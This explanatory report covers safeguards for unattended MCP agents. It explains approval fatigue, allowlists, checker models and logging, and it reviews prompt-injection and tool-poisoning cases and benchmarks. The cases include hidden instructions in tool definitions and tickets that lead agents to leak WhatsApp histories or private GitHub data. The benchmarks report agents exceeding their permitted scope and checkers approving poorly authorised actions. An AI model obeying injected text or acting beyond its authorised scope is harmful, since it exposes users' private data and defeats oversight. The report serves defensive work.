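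The project evidently doesn't intend "always" to rule out unattended runs, as it would on a strict reading, since its roadmap includes agents that act for an absent user. On a looser reading, a person may use the power to deny calls in advance, by writing rules, and afterwards, by stopping the agent. The specification doesn't define which calls could safely run with only those controls.

The Model Context Protocol's firm requirements in this area apply to servers, which must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their output. A company that doesn't fully trust a server can't rely on it to do this, so the host has to supply its own safeguards.

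### How carefully people approve calls

Approval rates help show how much protection is lost when no one is there to approve each tool call. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. A high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most commands are routine and deserve approval.

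In an experiment from the same publication, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them.

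Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human testers caught six that it allowed, so 110 got past both. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap between the checker and the testers is too large for these factors to explain entirely.

A nightly agent with good rules is therefore not necessarily less safe than a daytime agent whose user clicks through a hundred prompts. A person who sees one unusual request a day may well catch more than those testers did.

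### Allowlists of tools and arguments

An allowlist is the most predictable substitute for human approval. The host permits listed tools and refuses everything else, whatever the model has read. The list can also restrict arguments, so that `post_message` works only for the support team's channel. An allowlist suits repetitive jobs like the nightly summary, where the administrator knows the necessary calls in advance.

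Allowlists often fail because people make them too broad. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. For 5% of users, the rule allowed every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports similar Python rules among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI.

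The equivalent mistake in MCP would be to allow a tool that runs any database query because the agent needs one report. A tool with a narrow purpose is much easier to allow.

A narrow rule can still allow a harmful call. The host can check that a message goes to the right channel, but it can't easily check that the message's free text leaves out a customer's home address. A rule for `close_ticket` can require a ticket number, but the number doesn't show whether the ticket is a duplicate.

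The agent must also not be able to change the rules. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a code repository cannot turn on automatic approval for its users, because Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's own files. The nightly agent's rules should be in a file that neither the agent nor its tool servers can edit.

### What a server's annotations are worth

A company with many servers may want to build its allowlist from the tools' own annotations. MCP added these in March 2025, and four of them describe risk. Model Context Protocol guidance from March 2026 gives their defaults and possible uses:

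| Annotation | What it describes | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | skip the prompt if true |
| `destructiveHint` | whether a change may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true | show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | whether repeating the same call has no further effect | false | retry after a failure if true |
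| `openWorldHint` | whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | true | treat the output as untrusted if true |

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may make changes, including destructive ones, may repeat them if called again, and may return text from unknown outside sources. Many servers omit the annotations, so a host that fully applied these defaults would stop for approval on almost every call to those servers. Clients differ in how strictly they apply them.

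Annotations cannot be a security boundary because, like tool descriptions, they are the developer's own unchecked claims. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. An honest developer can also get an annotation wrong, or forget to update it when adding a feature to the tool. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let clients decide how much weight to give it.

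A host can safely accept an unknown server's claim that a tool is destructive, because the worst result is an unnecessary approval prompt. A read-only label is useful only if it lets the host skip a check, and the host is then relying on the label being true. For the help-desk server, the administrator can use annotations to draft the list of tools that run without approval, test each tool, and keep the final list in the host.

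Annotations also describe a tool, not a particular call. The same tool, with the same annotations, could close one duplicate ticket or 5,000 tickets. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists annotations that change between calls as an open question, along with how annotations should relate to human approval.

### Approving a whole plan

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The plans may be partly to blame for being worse, but a plan at least gives a person something meaningful to disagree with. In the afternoon, Maria can read one page that describes which tickets the agent may close and which refunds it may pay.

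Approving a plan suits a job whose steps are known and whose limits someone can write down. It fails when the plan leaves out a limit that everyone at the company takes for granted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code) on 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asked to delete old experiment files without specifying whose. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but an agent tried to delete a colleague's.

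The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope. In 132 of them, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Out-of-scope changes were made in 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence naming the permitted owner, component and environment, and reran every task. This time, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

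For the nightly agent, "close duplicate tickets" should therefore become something like "close a ticket only if the same customer has an older open ticket about the same order". A company would probably gain less than the agents in the experiment did, because the sentences added there came from the answer key and left nothing out, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents. The approved plan is still only text in the model's context, and a customer's ticket can contain text that leads the agent to deviate from the plan.

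### A second model that judges each call

A separate model can check each proposed call and approve or block it. This suits work too varied for a complete allowlist. It also reduces time spent waiting for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides which tool calls run without approval. Tools that can't change anything, and edits inside the project's folder, run without a check. For everything else, including calls to outside tool servers, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks a call, it examines the call again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms.

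The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to approve a call, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex checks actions that the agent tries to take outside its sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

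Published results for these checkers vary enormously:

| Checker | Source | Bad actions in the test | Bad actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | invented cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | not reported |
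| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues | 24 out-of-scope actions | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues | 84 out-of-scope actions | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues | 35 out-of-scope actions | 80% | 31% |

The companies mostly tested actions that look dangerous, such as sending out secrets or deleting data. Yang and colleagues tested ordinary actions on the wrong target, which look like permitted ones unless the checker has information about the limit. They found no statistically significant evidence that the checkers could distinguish these actions from permitted ones. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

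Stating the limit explicitly also helped the checkers. Given the same recorded actions with an explicit scope, Claude Code's checker missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's between 20% and 26%, and all three blocked fewer legitimate actions. The checker therefore needs the same written limits as the agent, and a company that buys a better checker instead of writing those limits down may gain very little.

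Anthropic found that in most of the remaining misses, its checker had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Codex's checker sometimes approved actions it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because they seemed small or reversible.

Some misses occurred because the checker lacked information. A command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show who owns the job, which may appear only in an earlier tool result. In a test that used a common checking procedure and an explicit scope, Yang and colleagues found that checkers missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. But including tool results exposes the checker to any attackers' text they contain, which is why Anthropic removes them. A host could avoid this tradeoff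 by looking up the owner itself and passing only that fact to the checker.

The same problem affects `close_ticket`. A checker given only two ticket numbers can't determine whether the tickets are duplicates. The help-desk server could compare the customer and order numbers in ordinary code, which would be more reliable than a model's judgment.

Prompt injection results look better, though they partly reflect the agents' own resistance to attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the automatic checks, 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the checks had little to stop. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, in a version OpenAI has since replaced. Trębacz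 and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

An unattended run also needs a rule for what happens after a tool call is blocked. Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if there is no interface for asking. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer, a second model, acts only on approval requests. An administrator who set the approval policy to "never" to stop prompts at night would therefore also turn off the reviewer.

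### A hypothetical checker in numbers

Suppose the nightly agent makes 100 calls a night for 100 nights, and 10 of the 10,000 calls are harmful. A checker catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. These figures are invented.

Caught: 10 × 0.90 = 9

Missed: 10 − 9 = 1

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Harmless share of blocked calls: 100 / (100 + 9) ≈ 92%

Although both error rates are low, about 11 of every 12 blocked calls are harmless, because harmless calls are far more common than harmful ones. Even if the false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, about 40 harmless calls would still be blocked, making up 82% of all blocked calls.

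If Maria reviews the blocked calls each morning, she sees about one a day, which is manageable. But she may go two weeks without seeing a harmful one and start approving calls out of habit. If the host ended the run at the first block, about 63% of nightly runs would end early, assuming the errors are independent. For most jobs, it is therefore sensible for the host to continue the run after a block.

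Continuing also gives a misled agent more attempts. If each harmful attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27% after three attempts and 88% after 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a checker may block the same idea every time or miss it every time, but the calculation shows why a host should stop after a few blocks. The averages also understate how much a single missed call can matter. Someone can reopen a ticket that the agent wrongly closed, but a refund to a thief is probably gone.

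### Limits on spending and on the number of calls

Spending and rate limits work without anyone judging a call's purpose. The company could cap refunds at €20 each and €200 a night. If every other safeguard failed, it would lose at most €200 a night in refunds, provided that the payment system or the host enforces the caps. The model could exceed a limit written only in its instructions.

These limits suit actions whose harm adds up over many calls, such as making payments, sending messages or closing tickets. They do little to prevent harm from a single call, such as posting a customer's medical details to the wrong channel. A patient attacker can also stay below the limit and take €200 every night, so the company needs someone to review the monthly total.

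Retries can use up a limit or get around it. If a refund call times out, the agent may get no confirmation of whether the payment went through. The NSA warns that MCP itself doesn't prevent a repeated call from taking effect again. The refund tool should accept a unique reference for each refund and pay only once per reference. The host should count every attempt towards the limit until the outcome is confirmed.

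A limit on calls also protects the servers from loops. If an event starts a run that causes another such event, the loop can continue overnight before anyone notices.

### Leaving actions for the morning

The agent can also prepare an action and leave it for a person to carry out. Programmers already work this way. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. The changes don't affect the main project until someone accepts them, so a mistake mainly wastes time.

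A queue suits actions that can wait and that a person can judge quickly. A refund usually qualifies, but an alert about a server running out of disk space does not. If the agent queues everything, the reviewer still has to work through the same long list of prompts the next morning.

The agent's action must also match what the person approved. If Maria approves a sentence such as "refund for late delivery" and the agent writes the call afterwards, the amount or the account could differ from what she expected. The host should save the exact call, show her its arguments and send that call unchanged. It should also check whether anything relevant has changed overnight, because a colleague may already have paid the customer.

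For the nightly agent, the administrator might combine these methods as follows:

| Call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read tickets and customer records | always allowed, up to 500 calls a night |
| Post the summary | allowed for one channel, once a night |
| Close a duplicate ticket | allowed if the server confirms the same customer and order, up to 30 a night |
| Pay a refund | prepared at night, paid after a person approves the exact amount and account |
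| Anything else | refused and recorded |

This agent doesn't need a second model to check its tool calls. If the team later lets it write replies to customers, a checking model would be worth adding for that one tool, because no fixed rule could judge the text.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct the run

If a customer complains that the company closed her ticket without an answer, the administrator has to reconstruct an unattended run to find out why. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal details. It recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Someone should be able to follow the records in sequence across sessions.

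A hypothetical record for the closed ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "2026-12-05T02:00Z",
  "trigger": "schedule",
  "identity": "support-night-agent",
  "server": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "tool": "close_ticket",
  "arguments": { "id": "48213", "duplicateOf": "48177" },
  "allowedBy": "rule: same customer and order",
  "rulesVersion": "12",
  "resultHash": "sha256:9f2c41..."
}
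```

The `allowedBy` field distinguishes a rule's decision from a model's or a person's. If a checker made the decision, the log should include its reasons. Yang and colleagues could not explain 10 of the 17 misses that remained in one of their Codex tests, because nobody had saved the checker's full reasoning. OpenAI's own Codex logs record user prompts, approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*.

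A hash can show whether a saved copy of a tool result is genuine, but nobody can recover the result from it. If a sentence in ticket 48177 misled the agent, the administrator needs the text as the agent saw it, because the ticket may have changed since. The company therefore has to store the results themselves for a while. These results contain customer data, so the logs need restricted access and a deletion date.

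Background tasks can break the sequence, because their results may arrive after the original call has ended. *ext tasks*, the documentation of a software library for the Tasks extension, describes one solution, in which the library starts a new trace for the background work and links it to the original tool call. The library also links each later status check to that call, so an investigator can start from any of them and find the whole history.

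The agent should be able to add to the log but not edit or delete it. The company also needs the logs kept by the services behind the tool servers, because the host can record only what passes through it. For example, an investigator would have had to check Postmark's delivery records to find the recipient that `postmark-mcp` secretly added.

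## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and tool results

The administrator's rules determine which of the nightly agent's calls go through, but the model still selects which calls to attempt, based on text written by others, some of whom may be attackers.

### Who controls the text

Suppose the company adds a fourth server, which converts refunds between currencies. Depending on whose text the attacker controls, hostile instructions could now reach the agent in three ways:

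| Where the text is | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile server's tool definition | the server's operator | the converter's description tells the model how to handle customer records |
| A hostile server's tool result | the server's operator | the converter returns an exchange rate followed by an instruction |
| An honest server's tool result | a stranger | a customer writes an instruction in a support ticket |

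An administrator can read a tool definition before the agent's first run, but not a tool result, which doesn't exist until the agent calls the tool. A hostile server can also return a different result each time. Choosing servers carefully protects against hostile operators but not against instructions a customer hides in a support ticket, because even a trustworthy help-desk server has to return what the customer wrote.

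A hostile server can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents, included servers that returned made-up results of a security check. These attacks succeeded in 26.7% of runs. (COPEX calls this "tool poisoning", a term that usually means instructions in a tool definition.)

Hostile text can also spread from one agent to another. The NSA warns that a second agent may treat the first one's output as instructions. If the nightly agent copies a sentence from a customer's ticket into its summary, that sentence will appear to come from inside the company to any other agent that reads the support team's channel.

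### Definitions that act before any call

The host loads every tool definition into the model's context at start-up, so the currency converter's definition is there while the model reads tickets, even on a night with no refunds to convert.

The AI security company Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and the code editor Cursor among the companies and products affected by tool poisoning.

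*Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, uses a tool that supposedly describes the user's computer to demonstrate the problem. The tool's definition contained an instruction to add text to every command the model ran, and this text opened the user's home folder to other accounts on the machine. The hosts and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while using other tools.

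An approval prompt for the hostile tool would not have helped, because the attack did not require the agent to call it. An allowlist that blocks calls to the currency converter but leaves its definition in the context would fail for the same reason. The host can remove the threat only by keeping the definition out of the model's context, either by disconnecting the server or by filtering the tool list before the model reads it.

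### How one server influences calls to another

MCP keeps servers from reading one another's messages, but most hosts put every server's tool definitions into one prompt. In a test, Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs connected a tool that added two numbers, with a definition that included a false statement about a separate email tool. The model then sent every email to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient.

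The email tool had not changed. Its server received a correctly formed request from a client with permission to send email, so there was no reason to refuse it. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes this as a confused deputy attack, with the agent as the deputy.

Running the hostile server in a container would not prevent this. A container can stop the server's code from reading files or contacting other machines, but the harmful text still reaches the model through the normal connection.

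This kind of influence doesn't always work. One COPEX attack, in which a hostile server registered tools meant to shadow a trusted server's tools, succeeded in only one of 135 runs. An attack in which a tool merely looked like a trusted one succeeded in 58.5% of runs.

### The WhatsApp case

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent connected to two servers. One was a legitimate server for the user's WhatsApp account. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

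The attacker's server first sent a harmless tool definition. The second time it started, it sent a different one, which changed how the model used WhatsApp. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The history left through the user's own WhatsApp account, and the attacker's server received no call and sent no data itself.

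Cursor, the host in the experiment, asked the user to approve the message. The prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but the chat history was off-screen to the right. A careful user could have scrolled across and found it, but no user is present in an unattended run.

The weakness was in the host, which let an untrusted server's definition influence a tool that could send private data and accepted a new definition without telling the user. No update to the WhatsApp server could have fixed either problem. Willison recommends that hosts show users the definitions and alert them to any change, and that approval prompts display the whole call. The simplest remedy is to leave the fact-of-the-day server out of any agent that can read private messages.

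Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a hostile server. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message. When the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. No tool definition had changed, so an alert about changed definitions could not have prevented the leak.

Invariant Labs found the attack slightly harder to carry out through tool results than through tool definitions. It suggests that models may learn in training to give results less authority, and that results are less prominent in the context. These explanations are guesses, and other findings are mixed.

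WhatsApp servers can also have ordinary software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records one published on 20 July 2026, with a severity of 7.7 out of 10. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, part of the server accepted requests from any program running under the same user account, including other tool servers. Those programs could send messages and read the user's files, so a hostile server could have attacked without involving the model. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw. No equivalent update exists for the attacks in the two experiments, because they depended on the model following instructions in text.

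### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that an agent could leak private data using only GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. In the demonstration, the attacker opened an issue containing a prompt injection on a small game's public repository.

The repository's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The change revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users set a tool to always be allowed and stop watching what the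 agent does.

The agent could read a stranger's text, read private data and publish in one run with one credential. The NSA blames the blanket access that users gave the GitHub server across all their repositories. The server's code worked as intended, and Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone.

Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also proposes a rule that limits each session to one repository, which would have stopped this leak but would also block legitimate work across two repositories. The company sells software that enforces such rules, though anyone can restrict a token's access without it.

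That August, GitHub introduced a partial remedy by having its server scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The scan can catch a leaked password or key, which often has a recognisable format, but it would probably not have caught the owner's salary or travel plans.

The nightly agent has a similar combination of access. It reads tickets from strangers, looks up private customer records and posts a summary. For now, the summary goes only to an internal channel, so a misled agent would reveal the records to colleagues who can mostly see them already. If the team later lets the agent reply to customers, an attacker could write a ticket that makes the agent reply with another customer's address.

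### MCPTox and the models of 2025

The two cases show that these attacks are possible but not how often they work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real servers. For each test, they added one invented tool with a poisoned definition to a server's real tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call.

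Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model used a genuine tool to follow an instruction in the poisoned definition, such as to read a private key. They counted it as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool instead, although the definition had still misled the model. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates understate how often the definitions changed the models' behaviour.

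The test covered 20 agent settings, some of which used the same model with step-by-step reasoning turned on or off. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text.

Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted succeeded most often, at a rate of 46.7%. They may be hard for a model to detect because the call is correct except for one value, such as an email's recipient.

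More capable models were often more vulnerable. With reasoning turned on, the attack success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to these models being better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

They also moved attacks written for tool results into tool definitions, where almost none worked. The model reads an instruction in a tool result shortly before it acts, but it reads one in a definition among the descriptions of other tools. How a model handles one kind of injection is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle the other.

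The models MCPTox tested are all old now, and its attacks were fixed texts that did not adapt to each model. Its figures are useful mainly as a record of how little models resisted these attacks in 2025.

### Poisoned definitions in 2026

*When the Manual Lies* (May 2026) ran 32 poisoning cases five times each on eight models. The models were again fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. In the cases that tried to inject code, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against six of the eight. The agents also completed the user's own request in at least 96% of those runs, so the company can't treat a correct summary in the morning as evidence that the night's run was safe.

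COPEX, from October 2026, tested newer models. Birhan and colleagues kept the rest of the agent the same and changed only the model, so differences between models did not come from different hosts. They ran five versions of each attack three times. Four of the attacks correspond to the ways that hostile text can reach the nightly agent:

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
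|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition makes the model call an unnecessary tool first | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Definition changes the arguments of a call | 0% | 67% | 100% | 93% |
| Tool result carries harmful content | 20% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| File contains a stranger's instructions | 0% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only 15 runs. If no attack succeeds in 15 independent runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. For most types of attack, Birhan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the attack had succeeded. A second model that judged the same runs agreed with the first 84.2% of the time.

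COPEX reports an average attack success rate of 64.4% across nine models and 25 types of attack, but that average includes attacks that no model could have resisted. One redirected the network connection between client and server and succeeded every time, because nothing about it appeared in the model's context. The rows in the table are better evidence about the models, and show that a model can resist one kind of poisoned definition completely and still follow another kind in 40% of runs.

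### Strangers' text in tool results

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to test injection through outside content. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and also hid it in its final reply. Concealment matters for the nightly agent because the support team normally reads only its summary.

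The share of all attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they needed to cause. A customer writing a ticket would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

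Gray Swan later built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic used it in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's safety tests. The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
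| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | not stated | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not stated | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not stated | 43.9% |

Anthropic was testing its own models against competitors'. It ran Claude without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called it the company's most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

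OpenAI's own tests ranked the GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates from August of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna when the instructions were in emails, web pages or tool results. When the attack was typed directly to Sol, only about 0.05% of attempts succeeded. A vendor that advertises resistance to "prompt injection" may mean resistance to these direct attacks, which matters little for an unattended agent.

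Gray Swan uses new scenarios in each round of its competition, so two models' scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Fixed attacks also understate what a determined attacker can do. Anthropic therefore ran tests in which attackers refined their text against its models. The card reports results for Opus 5 with reasoning turned on:

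| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success after adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the first two settings, the safeguard was probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts. In the browser test, the safeguard was auto mode, which combines probes with a second model that checks the agent's calls.

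The attacks in Anthropic's card were placed in content the agent read while working, such as tool results and web pages. The card gives no rate for poisoned tool definitions. A company that chose Opus 5 for its 0.2% rate would have good evidence about how the model handles malicious tickets, but little about how it handles a currency converter with a poisoned definition.

### From one attempt to many nights

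A success rate of 0.2% sounds negligible, but an unattended agent may read hostile text many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker sends the help desk one malicious ticket every night for a year. At Opus 5's rate for a single attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

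1 − 0.998³⁶⁵ ≈ 52%

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, the chance reaches 61% within 30 nights:

1 − 0.969³⁰ ≈ 61%

Here, *n* is the number of malicious texts the agent reads, not the number of nights it runs. Most companies don't get a malicious ticket every night, and the benchmark's attacks were unusually strong. But one text can reach many agents. If 1,000 companies' agents read the same malicious web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, two of them will obey it on average.

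The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which published results can test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for two older models. In this table, the predictions use each model's success rate for one attempt:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
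| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's prediction is too high every time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one agent in ten obeys every malicious text and the other nine never do. One attempt per agent succeeds against 10% of the agents, and 1,000 attempts per agent still succeed against only 10%, because each agent responds the same way every time.

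Successes were clustered in the same way in Opus 5's programming test. Only 13 of the 40 scenarios had a success within 200 attempts, compared with the roughly 27 expected if every attempt had the average 0.56% chance of succeeding.

This is less reassuring for a single company than it seems, because an administrator can't tell from an average whether the nightly agent resembles one of the 27 scenarios that resisted attack or one of the 13 that didn't. If it resembles one of the 13, its *p* is well above the published rate, and a few tickets may be enough for an attack to succeed.

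Attackers can also learn from their failures, in which case *p* rises with each attempt and the formula underestimates the risk. In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successes against each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that a real attacker who keeps trying is more likely to be noticed. That protection is weaker at night, unless somebody reads the logs or the host raises an alarm.

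### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is good evidence that newer models resist injection better. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8. In the programming test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% to 0.56%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says that attackers' failure in all 129 browser scenarios suggests the problem may be nearly solved, at least in Anthropic's own software.

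Attackers succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode on, but in 11 without safeguards. Against the older Opus 4.8, they succeeded in one scenario with auto mode on and 81 without it. Most of the protection in this test came from the checks around the model, and replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 made little difference once those checks were in place.

General ability is also a poor guide to resistance. In the same browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Yet Mythos 5 resisted the fixed attacks of the Gray Swan benchmark better than Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5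 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. A model's training seems to matter more than its general ability, so an administrator should look up injection results for the exact model and not assume that the newest or most expensive one is safest.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models are better at attacking other models.

The opposing view is that the problem is structural. Willison argued in 2025 that it doesn't come from MCP itself and will arise whenever a model with tools can read untrusted text. The NSA similarly warns against treating MCP's risks as separate faults that developers can patch one at a time. This view has support from the mathematical proof that a transformer cannot perfectly prevent injection without an enforced separation between instructions and data. The proof doesn't establish how often attacks must succeed.

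*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on two older and three newer models, using a related standard through which web pages offer tools to agents in a browser. Three attacks that relied on persuasive tool descriptions were less successful against the newer models, with average success rates falling from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. The rates for two attacks that exploited how pages register tools hardly changed, with one falling from 100% to 94% and the other staying at 100%. A model can learn to distrust a suspicious description, but it has little evidence that a tool is false when the browser presents it as genuine.

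Dziemian and colleagues found more evidence that models share a weakness. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models from several companies. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. They conclude that, besides training models better, developers need to restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling agents' actions.

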